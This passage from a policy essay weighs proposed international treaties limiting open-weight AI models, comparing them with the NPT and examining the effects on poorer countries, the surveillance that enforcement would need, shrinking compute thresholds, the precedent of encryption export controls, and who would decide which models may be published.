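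In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone. It has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. But its supporters also stayed in the NPT, because they resent that treaty's terms but still prefer it to a world with 30 nuclear powers. NPT members have argued bitterly for half a century over the charge that the treaty is discriminatory, but it has survived, and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal.

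### What countries without frontier developers would lose

If a treaty limited publishing weights, the countries that host frontier developers would still have the models on those companies' machines, but everyone else would lose the version they can download.

Many governments now rely on such downloads. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries outside the United States and China. The ten newcomers in the first half of 2026 were all lower- or middle-income countries, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay. Most new projects build data centres or provide computing power. Projects that produce a model and disclose its base usually started from a foreign open-weight model. Three-fifths of these foreign bases are American. Meta's Llama underlies 14 of the 25 national models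 that disclose a base, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, and Alibaba's Qwen appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

Local languages are one reason. Rohozinski describes a version of Qwen that researchers in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages, which few large companies prioritize. Confidentiality is another reason. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than one of Meta's models.

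The third reason is fear of a foreign government. In June 2026, Washington made Anthropic block foreigners from its newest models. People abroad worried less about what the models could do than about an American "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held that month. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former US official, predicts that much of the world will now prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

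If only the United States or only China banned releasing model weights, Uganda could still get new models from the other country, such as Llama or Qwen. A treaty that both joined would end new releases from both. This objection therefore becomes stronger if China signs, unlike Hedlin's warning about losing the market to China.

#### A preview from Beijing

China has already proposed something similar on its own. Its draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. They apply when someone deploys a restricted model overseas but not when foreigners use it through an online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could therefore keep paying a Chinese company for access to the model, while Beijing decided who could have the weights. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential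 shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open-weight models.

Six days later, an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in Singapore's main newspaper, concluded that Beijing was still allowing open releases while making clear that it could stop them. It predicted that a real cut-off would hurt start-ups and research institutions around the world even more than China's own AI industry.

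In *Open or closed AI?*, published in the same newspaper in August, Jaipragas (2026) had advised small countries not to pick a side early, because both superpowers had shown they would shut off frontier models when it suited them.

A short-lived US rule of January 2025 came even closer to copying the NPT's classes. It sorted countries into tiers, with close allies at the top, most of the world under limits in the middle, and China and other rivals at the bottom. Because the rule exempted published weights, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called open-source AI an "escape hatch" for the middle tier. A limit on release would remove that option.

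#### How large the loss would be

Countries could go on adapting the models they already have, except under Miotti's ban on possession. Someone could train a 14-billion-weight model on about 119 billion tokens of Swahili or Yoruba before MIRI's draft would require a report. That is more text than anyone has collected for many African languages. But the models they start from would get older, as would the ones researchers use.

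A treaty's effect on countries that train their own models would depend on what it restricts. Projects to train such models now make up about 40% of the national model projects that CNAS tracks, partly because governments fear being cut off. All of them lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion weights, so a ban on releasing frontier models would not affect them. A low cap on training would be harder on the leading companies, but it would also stop the countries trying hardest to do without those companies. For example, the larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times MIRI's cap. Under that cap, Switzerland could keep Apertus but could not legally train its replacement at that scale.

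### Are weights like warheads?

The nuclear specialists Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. But models differ from warheads in ways that support both sides of the treaty debate.

Civilian use is the difference that helps objectors most. A country that gave up the bomb under the NPT could still build power stations. The line between civilian and military use is never perfectly clean, but inspectors can measure the difference, because the uranium in reactor fuel is usually less than 5% fissile, while a weapon needs about 90%. With AI, people may be able to use the same weight file to translate court documents and to break into a hospital's network. With present methods, nobody can release the first ability and reliably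 hold back the second. A country that accepted a release limit would therefore give up useful things that Article II of the NPT did not require anyone to give up.

A developer can make another copy of a model for almost nothing, so refusing one to a poor country looks much meaner than refusing it a reactor. But the recipient can make more copies just as cheaply, so the supplier can't control weights the way a uranium supplier controls fuel, by counting what it ships and asking for the spent fuel back.

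Copying a weight file takes no rare material, but training a new model takes scarce chips, which limits who could catch up unaided. Rohozinski cites figures that put about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in the United States and 15% in China. The world was therefore divided before anyone drafted a treaty, and open weights have done the most to narrow the gap. An objector can fairly complain that a release limit would restrict open weights without making access to chips any more equal.

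The gap would also shrink if governments did nothing. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, within reach of many governments. Enriching uranium has never become cheaper at anything like that rate. The NPT denied most countries a technology that stayed difficult. A treaty that also froze training methods, as MIRI proposes, would have to keep training difficult when it would otherwise become easy, so resentment would probably grow faster than it did under the NPT.

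The comparison also supports the case for a treaty in one way that objectors rarely mention. Most countries joined the NPT because it made them safer, since their neighbours gave up the bomb too. Poor countries have much to fear from cheap hacking tools, because their hospitals and power companies are among the slowest to install security fixes. A limit that kept the most dangerous models off criminals' computers might help a country like Ghana more than a company like Google.

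Few governments outside the great powers seem to see catastrophic AI risk as their own concern yet. According to Stanford FSI, their debates have centered on dependence, foreign extraction of data and profits, and jobs, more than on cyberattacks, biological weapons or rogue AI. The workshop's participants thought a serious failure of critical infrastructure could change this. Until that happens, many governments will think a treaty justified by the risk of human extinction addresses other countries' worries.

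### Equal rules, unequal rulers

Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT's, and they quote its promise that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be open to all. Their central prohibition differs from the NPT's because Article I of their draft forbids every member, including the United States and China, to develop or deploy superintelligence. They note that the NPT contains an existing threat, while their treaty would prevent one from arising. They cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans such weapons for everybody, as a closer precedent. Because nobody has a superintelligence, the ban would not create a group of members allowed to keep one.

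The agreement would preserve an existing inequality, because most of the closed models that companies could keep running, and that newcomers could not legally match, are American or Chinese. The day it took effect would be a cutoff, like 1 January 1967 in the NPT. But the comparison fits a ban on publication alone better, because that would let closed developers pull further ahead. Such a ban is arguably worse than the NPT, since the five nuclear powers at least promised to negotiate on disarmament.

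MIRI's draft gives countries a less equal say in governance than the NPT does. Under the NPT, each of the five nuclear powers can veto an amendment, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, answers to a board of 35 countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons. MIRI would begin with a council of two, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities" and say a small council can change the rules quickly. A government could accept the ban on superintelligence but refuse to take orders from that council.

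Refusing to join would also have worse consequences than it did in 1970. India stayed out of the NPT and lost most nuclear trade for three decades, but other countries never claimed a general right to stop it running its own reactors. MIRI's draft would bar non-members from owning or operating AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". That is hard to argue with if one country outside the agreement could end the world, but a country that doubts this premise will see two rivals agreeing to license everyone else's computers.

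### What the remedies are worth

Drafters and governments have offered the have-nots a share of the benefits, guaranteed access and, eventually, a role in making decisions. The NPT made similar promises about benefits and access, and more than fifty years of practice show how such promises turn out.

#### Sharing the benefits

MIRI's preamble includes the phrase "seeking to preserve access" to AI's benefits, which is a weaker commitment than Article IV of the NPT, where peaceful nuclear technology is an "inalienable right". Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions as a fallback for countries reluctant to join.

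China has promised other countries more help with AI than it has bound itself to give. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that in July Xi Jinping offered to help other countries develop AI, promote Chinese open-source models and train thousands of specialists across the developing world. China has also founded a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes its strategy as courting the Global South for help in setting international norms. But according to The Wire China (2026), Reuters had reported nine days before Xi spoke that Chinese officials were discussing limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, including, at the strictest, a ban on public release.

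The NPT's record on sharing is mixed. The IAEA has given poorer members valuable help with cancer treatment, crops and pest control, funded largely by voluntary contributions. But after India's nuclear test in 1974, the supplier countries formed a group and restricted sales of equipment that could make either reactor fuel or bombs. Members with clean records complained that Article IV had promised them access to that equipment. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its ban on trade with countries that did not accept full inspections. India, a large country that had never joined the NPT, thus received much of what loyal members had been promised for joining.

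The same thing could easily happen with AI. Stanford FSI found that trading access for safety commitments looked most workable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It is unclear what a country like Nepal would offer. Even a country with something to withhold may be able to threaten to withhold it only once, because its customers would then look for other suppliers.

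In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions, and Article V of the nuclear treaty promised every member a share in the savings. The idea proved dirty and impractical, so no non-nuclear member ever received such an explosion. If an AI treaty guaranteed access to named models, or to the models of 2027, that promise could become just as worthless within a few years. To stay useful, it would have to cover whatever models the leading members were using themselves.

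#### Guaranteeing access

Access to a hosted service is easy to promise and to cut off. Stanford FSI reports that other countries often do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust they will seek leverage rather than rely on assurances. CNAS, which wants American technology to spread, says that no country, not even the closest ally, will accept depending on it completely.

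The IAEA eventually provided a partial answer for nuclear fuel. It owns a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel a large reactor, which a member can buy if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. The fuel arrived in 2019, almost half a century after the NPT took effect. An AI counterpart might hold copies of approved models for members that had lost their service. Unlike uranium, weights are never used up, but handing over the file once could undo the limit for everybody.

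Without such a treaty, though, countries depend on new releases that either superpower can stop at any time. Sharma compares this with Ethiopia, which in 2006 took $1.5 billion in Chinese credit for a telephone network because the money came without demands to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later had to split the work between two Chinese suppliers. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. A binding promise of access might be better than this dependence, even if governments kept the promise only partly.

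Article I of the NPT forbids the five recognized nuclear states to give nuclear weapons to anyone. A treaty that banned only the public release of weights would still let the United States and China share them privately with governments they favored. Kazakhstan's national model, built with help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly uses a base model that was never published. Such private deals would spare some countries the loss of access, but they would make access a reward for loyalty.

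#### Widening the membership

Scher and colleagues expect their council to admit other states "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but this gives no state a right to a seat, and it favours countries that are already strong. The NPT is a discouraging precedent, because its class of nuclear-weapon states has had the same five members since the beginning, and changing the cutoff date for membership in Article IX would need the consent of all five.

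The non-nuclear states had one source of power over the NPT, because its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 the non-nuclear states agreed to extend it for ever in return for a promise of a nuclear test ban by 1996 and support for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but the United States and China never ratified it and it has never entered into force. The Middle East zone has not been created either.

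A country without frontier developers therefore has good reason to insist on a fixed term, with access promised by set dates and a vote on renewal after, say, five years. MIRI would object that restrictions on superintelligence cannot safely lapse on a schedule, since its agreement is meant to last until the danger has passed. Negotiators could answer this by making the ban on superintelligence permanent and letting only the limits on ordinary open models expire unless members renewed them.

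## What surveillance would enforcement require?

Objectors see no acceptable way for governments to enforce a treaty, whatever its terms. Checking only the companies that register and report would burden people who would have obeyed anyway, while everyone else went on copying files. To stop the copying, officials would have to inspect private network traffic and computers.

Critics have mostly made this argument about national rules. An essay on Just Security predicts that export controls on open-source models would be "porous and ineffective", and Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether governments could implement a ban on open-weight models at all. A treaty would close one gap, since a developer could not simply publish from another member's territory, but it would do nothing about copies on people's hard drives.

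A version of this dilemma arose in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose weights had not been published. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was difficult to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Enforcing a rule against some users meant checking everyone's identity or withdrawing the service entirely. A treaty that stopped a release worldwide would at least not require nationality checks.

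### From chip factories to laptops

Governments could act at six points. The first involves a handful of companies and the last involves nearly everyone.

| Enforcement point | What officials would monitor | Whose rights this touches | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Production, sales and shipments | Manufacturers and their customers | Large new training runs |
| Data centres | Power, network traffic and workloads | Operators, and customers whose data they hold | Large training runs; use of the very largest models |
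| Developers | Training plans, staff and publications | Companies and researchers | Training and first publication |
| Hosting sites | Uploaded files | Anyone who shares a model | Easy public copying |
| Networks | Internet traffic | All internet users | Some private copying |
| Personal computers | Private files and programs | Every owner | Possession and private use |

Chip making is the easiest activity to supervise. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. Their draft would have officials track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre and halt production at any plant they could not monitor. The companies and their customers would lose some commercial secrecy, but few private individuals would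 notice. The tracking would start after smugglers had already taken, by the drafters' estimate, between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. Inspectors in a data centre would be examining company machines that also process hospital records and private conversations.

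Officials can best enforce a limit on release by focusing on developers, because few companies can train a model near the frontier. If one of them posted its weights publicly, officials could see the breach without wiretaps. They would need deeper access only to catch secret training or an employee planning to leak the weights.

After a leak, or a release from a country outside the treaty, governments would turn to the hosting sites. In August 2026, during the debate about American rules, Tech Policy Press published a reply to the claim that limits can't be enforced: the law can reach hosting sites and cloud companies even if it can't reach every user. Hugging Face already has access to the public files it hosts, so checking them would not be very intrusive. A site can compare each upload with a digital fingerprint of the prohibited model, as platforms do with known images of child abuse.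 But people download open models largely to alter them, and an altered file may no longer match. The site would then have to judge whether an uploaded model was derived from a prohibited one, and a cautious company would probably delete legitimate work as well.

Internet providers could look for weights in transit, but encryption hides the contents of most traffic, and a terabyte of weights is no more data than about 140 hours of 4K video. To do much better, a government would have to weaken encryption for everybody. A Belgian music rights society sought a milder measure, an order making an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated songs. Europe's top court ruled out such an order in 2011, partly because it could infringe customers' rights to data protection and to receive information.

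Some open models already run on personal computers, as Hedlin notes. Apple's experience suggests how people would react to searches of those computers. In 2021 it announced software that would check iPhone photos against known child abuse images before the photos reached its cloud service. Privacy researchers warned that governments could make the company search for other things, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. Many people run a model themselves to keep their information private. According to Lawfare, Hugging Face used a self-hosted model to investigate its July break-in, which let it guarantee that none of its sensitive data left the company.

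Even Scher and colleagues call monitoring consumer computers "certainly not morally desirable". A rule against publishing weights doesn't require such monitoring, but Miotti's ban on possessing them would require it if governments took the ban literally.

### The powers in MIRI's draft

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each member would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips elsewhere and use them remotely. Members would update their register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Monitoring could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and rerunning a customer's declared work to verify the declaration.

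The search gets more intrusive as the clusters get smaller. The drafters rely on satellite images, sales records and visits to find the biggest clusters. Satellites are useless for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips, so the drafters suggest sting operations, surveillance of the black market and payments to owners who come forward. Police would then be looking for owners such as a university department with two dozen chips. The drafters expect this stage of the search to take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in their own articles.

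If a member suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and meanwhile officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year. But each inspection would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The provision would therefore work best against countries with no seat on the council.

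American law would also slow inspections. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection that a site's owner refused. A judge might want to see evidence an intelligence agency would rather keep secret. The warrant requirement protects the owner's rights, but it makes a 24-hour deadline difficult to meet.

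Scher and colleagues expect much of the evidence to come from spying. Members would use satellites, intercepted signals and cyber capabilities to check on each other, and would promise not to interfere with this monitoring or to use "deliberate concealment measures". Older arms control treaties use similar language, but for missile silos and test flights. The draft treaty doesn't specify whether a data centre's ordinary encryption would count as concealment. If it would, the treaty could discourage good security at the places that hold the most dangerous models.

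Enforcement would also involve monitoring people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on related ones. The treaty's staff could track where those researchers worked, and the two governments could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including ones that used to do AI research. EleutherAI could fit that description. The drafters say the researcher's home government could oversee an interview to prevent misconduct, but this may not reassure a Chinese dissident working in Paris, because the overseer would be the Chinese government.

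The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Open-source development is much less organized, and contributors may be unpaid, use pseudonyms and never attend a conference. The drafters count Hugging Face's 8 million users, as of April 2025, among people with at least some relevant knowledge.

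The whistleblower rules are easier for a civil libertarian to like because they protect individuals against states and companies. Informants could report anonymously, members could not enforce non-disclosure agreements against them, and governments would offer asylum to them and their families. The accompanying advice that leaders present reporting hidden chips as a patriotic duty is less appealing.

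### Why the permitted computer keeps shrinking

A cluster at the 16-chip limit would escape routine monitoring, so the limit has to be low enough to make dangerous training impractical. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI calculations. If training keeps the chips busy half the time:

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations per second

At that speed, a run takes about 14 days to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which a developer must report it, and about four years to reach the 10^24 cap. Scher and colleagues get half these times because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Few people would wait even two years for one model.

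The limit depends on training methods staying as they are. On the trend the drafters cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year:

computation needed after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

| Years of progress | Computation needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | Largest cluster that would still need four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4 years | 16 H100s |
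| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days | 0.6 H100s |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days | 0.2 H100s |

After three years, anyone with a permitted cluster could train a model that had once needed the full cap in under two months. To restore the original four-year delay, the treaty would have to lower the limit to less than one H100. A year later, the limit would have to be a fifth of an H100, roughly the speed of a top gaming card sold in 2025. Soon after, the training run would fall below the reporting level and need no permission on any machine.

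Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of the usual trend. But progress might slow under a treaty, since researchers often find better methods through large experiments that the cap would forbid.

Published weights make the problem worse, because people can start from a finished model. The draft's limit on retraining an existing model is 10^23 operations, which 16 H100s would reach in about five months. A small group could therefore exceed that limit on hardware it is allowed to keep at home.

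Drafters who want the cap to last can either keep lowering it as the computing requirement falls, until they are regulating home computers, or try to stop people from discovering better methods. MIRI chose the second, so its draft restricts research and tracks researchers. The drafters say they are "not excited" about this but consider it necessary. This approach spares hobbyists with gaming computers but places a much heavier burden on scientists. A treaty covering only model releases would avoid that burden, but a small group could then train a dangerous model privately once methods had improved enough.

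### Lessons from encryption

Governments have tried to stop the spread of software before. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have done far worse than controls on physical goods.

The best-known failure is the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

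American companies that obeyed the controls shipped versions with deliberately weak encryption so they could sell abroad without a special licence. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using one of these weak modes. Criminals and foreign governments had long had access to strong encryption by then, so law-abiding users suffered much of the harm.

US officials relaxed export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 they took commercial encryption off the list of munitions but continued to control it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the usual guidance on publishing technical material still did not cover encryption software. Rules issued in January and October 2000 relaxed the controls much further. The October rule ended a 30-day waiting period for exports to a group of favoured countries (Federal Register, 2000). According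 to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, public encryption source code is now free of these controls once the publisher has sent an email notice.

Scher and colleagues list the encryption rules among the precedents for restricting AI research. They say their precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures work, and that caution is well deserved for the encryption rules.

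Frontier model weights are harder to recreate than encryption software. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, so suppressing one copy achieved very little, but a research paper isn't enough to produce a frontier model's weights because someone has to pay for the training. If the few developers able to do that all stopped publishing weights, the supply of new open models at the frontier would mostly end. But a released model is as easy to copy as PGP was, and a treaty that left out one major producer would have little power to stop the spread of any models that producer released.

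#### What current export law does

American export law generally does not restrict published information, and the short-lived rule of January 2025 did not restrict open weights. NSPC (2025), a national security policy centre at the University of Virginia, says that open-weight models fall outside any licensing regime and recommends that policymakers look into regulating transfers of weights. It adds that officials can rarely learn how someone eventually uses or alters a digital file.

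Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow the exemption. The current rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, already exclude some encryption software and certain files used to make guns. The gun exclusion is the closer model for weights because it covers files that a person can put straight into a machine. A similar rule could require a licence before anyone posted the weights of a named class of models. It would give officials a clear case against a company in California that posted weights without a licence, but gun files still circulate online despite the existing rule.

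Khawam thinks export controls can help if they act at the right chokepoints, but agrees that developers lose control of weights once they are public (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Hedlin worries that a purely American limit would push other countries towards Chinese models, and an August piece on Just Security raises the same concern. That objection would not apply to a treaty that China enforced, which would leave only the problem of existing copies and producers outside the treaty.

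The Atlantic Council, like Howard, would rather "regulate conduct, not code". This approach intrudes much less on privacy and may be enough for fraud, but it offers little protection against an attack so damaging that a later conviction would hardly matter.

### Can enforcement be less intrusive?

Supporters of limits reply that governments already supervise dangerous industries. Scher and colleagues note that every American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors, and that slaughterhouses may not operate unless an inspector is present. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear sites through more than 1,400 cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals on equipment and material. These examples show that businesses can operate under constant inspection. Scher and colleagues also cite the American government's extensive surveillance, including of its own people, but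 a civil-liberties group that opposes this surveillance would be unlikely to accept it as a reason for more.

The nuclear precedents offer much stronger support for monitoring data centres than for searching for copies of model weights. Inspectors can count fuel rods and seal containers, but they have no equivalent way to secure a file that already exists on thousands of private disks.

A second reply is that the law could limit the new powers. Scher and colleagues suggest general safeguards against abuse, and under their proposal inspectors would report only what was relevant to the treaty. But another clause weakens this protection by requiring the treaty's technical staff to pass everything they receive to both the US and Chinese governments, with no power to filter or withhold it. A Canadian company that trusted the inspectors might still object to those governments receiving its information.

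Technology could reduce how much inspectors need to see. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could prevent large-scale training while allowing ordinary use. Inspectors could check the cables without reading anyone's prompts. Measurements of power and heat would provide further clues. Chips that can prove how much computation they performed without revealing the data would be better still, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a hostile government. Until then, they want inspectors to have physical access.

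Anthony Aguirre, who also wants to prevent superintelligence, goes further in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, and rejects the claim that a cap on computation needs "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance". He would enforce the cap through security features in the chips and the cooperation of a handful of large companies. Oversight of these companies could consist of automatic usage reports, with no access to models or data, and outsiders could inspect the reporting software to make sure it collected nothing else.

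Aguirre's plan can be gentler largely because its limits are higher. It would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's figure, and require reports only for systems that run at about the speed of 1,000 H100s or more, or that were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer could use 250 times the computation that DeepSeek-R1 took without reaching the cap. The plan would therefore leave most open developers' training alone and deal with dangerous releases separately, through licences. Aguirre also concedes that faster chips will bring smaller clusters, perhaps even single processors, under the rules, and that better methods may require a lower cap, so his plan only delays the problem of shrinking thresholds.

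These technical replies address only training. Slow cables can prevent a large training run, and chips can provide proof that they were not used in one, but neither measure prevents an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk. Supervision of large facilities also would not stop someone from sending a downloaded model to a friend, though it could make the biggest models harder to use. Kimi K3 needs more than twice as many H100s as MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, so a private group that ran it at full speed on such chips would break the draft's rules. The limit would not affect smaller models, or large ones if people found ways to run them on less hardware.

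To restrict copying as well, a government could require strict security from developers before release and order the main hosting sites to remove prohibited files. That would keep a banned model away from most casual users and most businesses, with a modest loss of privacy. Determined people would still find copies, and pursuing them would require inspecting private messages and disks. Even then, a government would probably miss many of the people it most wanted to catch.

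## Who would decide which models may be published?

Someone has to decide that a model is prohibited before a government can order a site to remove it. Objectors doubt that any international body deserves this power. A national regulator that decides badly has to face voters, newspapers and courts, and the developer can try to publish in another country. Under a treaty, one bad decision could apply in every member state.

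### The proposed decision-makers

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would give political power to an Executive Council, which would start with the United States and China and make new decisions only if both agreed. The treaty's expert staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would propose technical definitions, keep the list of approved training methods and order a developer to pause a training run that looked worrying. Either Council member could veto the staff's decisions. The Council would appoint the staff's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once.

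In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of an unmonitored chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. If the Director-General lowered the training cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, for example, a Canadian laboratory's approved run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would immediately become illegal. The old cap would return after thirty days unless the United States and China both confirmed the change. The draft doesn't say whether the Director-General could then make the same change again.

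These officials would decide which models a developer could train. They would not rule on publication, because the draft has no article about releasing weights. If governments later wanted an international ruling on publication, they would probably ask these officials for it.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), would have national AI safety institutes decide whether to pause a model's development. These institutes, the government bodies that test models, would also set the computation threshold, and member states would enforce any pause. The proposal has no voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the British institute cleared a model and the Japanese one objected.

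ControlAI would turn the institutes into independent national regulators that license developers. Its brief on Britain adds a licence for applications built on an approved model, which would be granted automatically if the application doesn't make the model significantly more capable. *A Narrow Path* introduces international institutions in its second stage. Its executive summary gives them the task of keeping the controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry, but doesn't include voting rules.

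### What a veto does

Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Suppose each country's inspectors misjudge one model in ten, and their mistakes are independent. A harmless model is then approved only if both judge it correctly, so the chance of wrongly refusing it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

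| Who must approve | Chance of refusing a harmless model | Chance of approving a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One country | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two countries | 19% | 1% |
| All of five countries | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five countries | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Vetoes make sense if a single wrong approval could end the world, as MIRI fears. For less extreme dangers, a majority vote works much better. Adding members is the usual remedy for an unrepresentative body, but if each new member also gets a veto, developers will face more refusals.

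Real inspectors would use many of the same tests and therefore make many of the same mistakes, so extra votes would help less than they do in the table. Inspectors would also refuse some models for reasons other than danger. A Chinese inspector might judge a model's danger correctly and still block it because it came from an American competitor.

### Do the experts answer to the people they bind?

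MIRI's experts would answer closely to two governments, which could veto their decisions, recall their chief and supply their whole regular budget. They would barely answer to anyone else. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and its own amendments would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed. Every member would get a representative in the division that classifies research, and a review conference every three years. A member could also leave on twelve months' notice, according to MIRI's summary, but the remaining members would then normally refuse to sell it AI chips. (Unequal rights among states are a separate complaint.)

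Scher and colleagues say their Council is modeled on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The resemblance is slight, since the IAEA's 35-country board makes most decisions by majority vote.

National institutes are more clearly accountable, but only to their own countries. Britain's institute answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament, and Parliament has little reason to care about a developer in Nairobi. Miotti's proposed compute-cap treaty does better on this point. Scholefield and colleagues note that its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

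### What the nuclear and chemical agencies decide

The IAEA's inspectors establish the facts, and its board, made up of governments, votes on whether they amount to a breach. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. Separating the two jobs didn't protect the inspectors from blame, but anyone could see which governments had voted for the finding.

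The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar division between its technical staff and an elected council of 41 countries. If one member demands a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on this procedure, but theirs go ahead only if both Council members agree.

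Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW licenses publication. National authorities license reactors, and physicists and chemists don't submit their papers to either agency for approval. The closest equivalent to ruling on a model is the OPCW's power to add substances to its lists of controlled chemicals. Its members added the Novichok nerve agents in November 2019, twenty months after the poisoning in Salisbury, England. At that pace, stronger models would replace an AI model long before an agency ruled on it.

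Some proposals stay closer to these precedents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, carry out inspections and promote shared access to AI. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international organisation would certify that countries meet common standards. Under that system, national regulators could rule on individual models, and a developer could challenge those rulings in its own country's courts.

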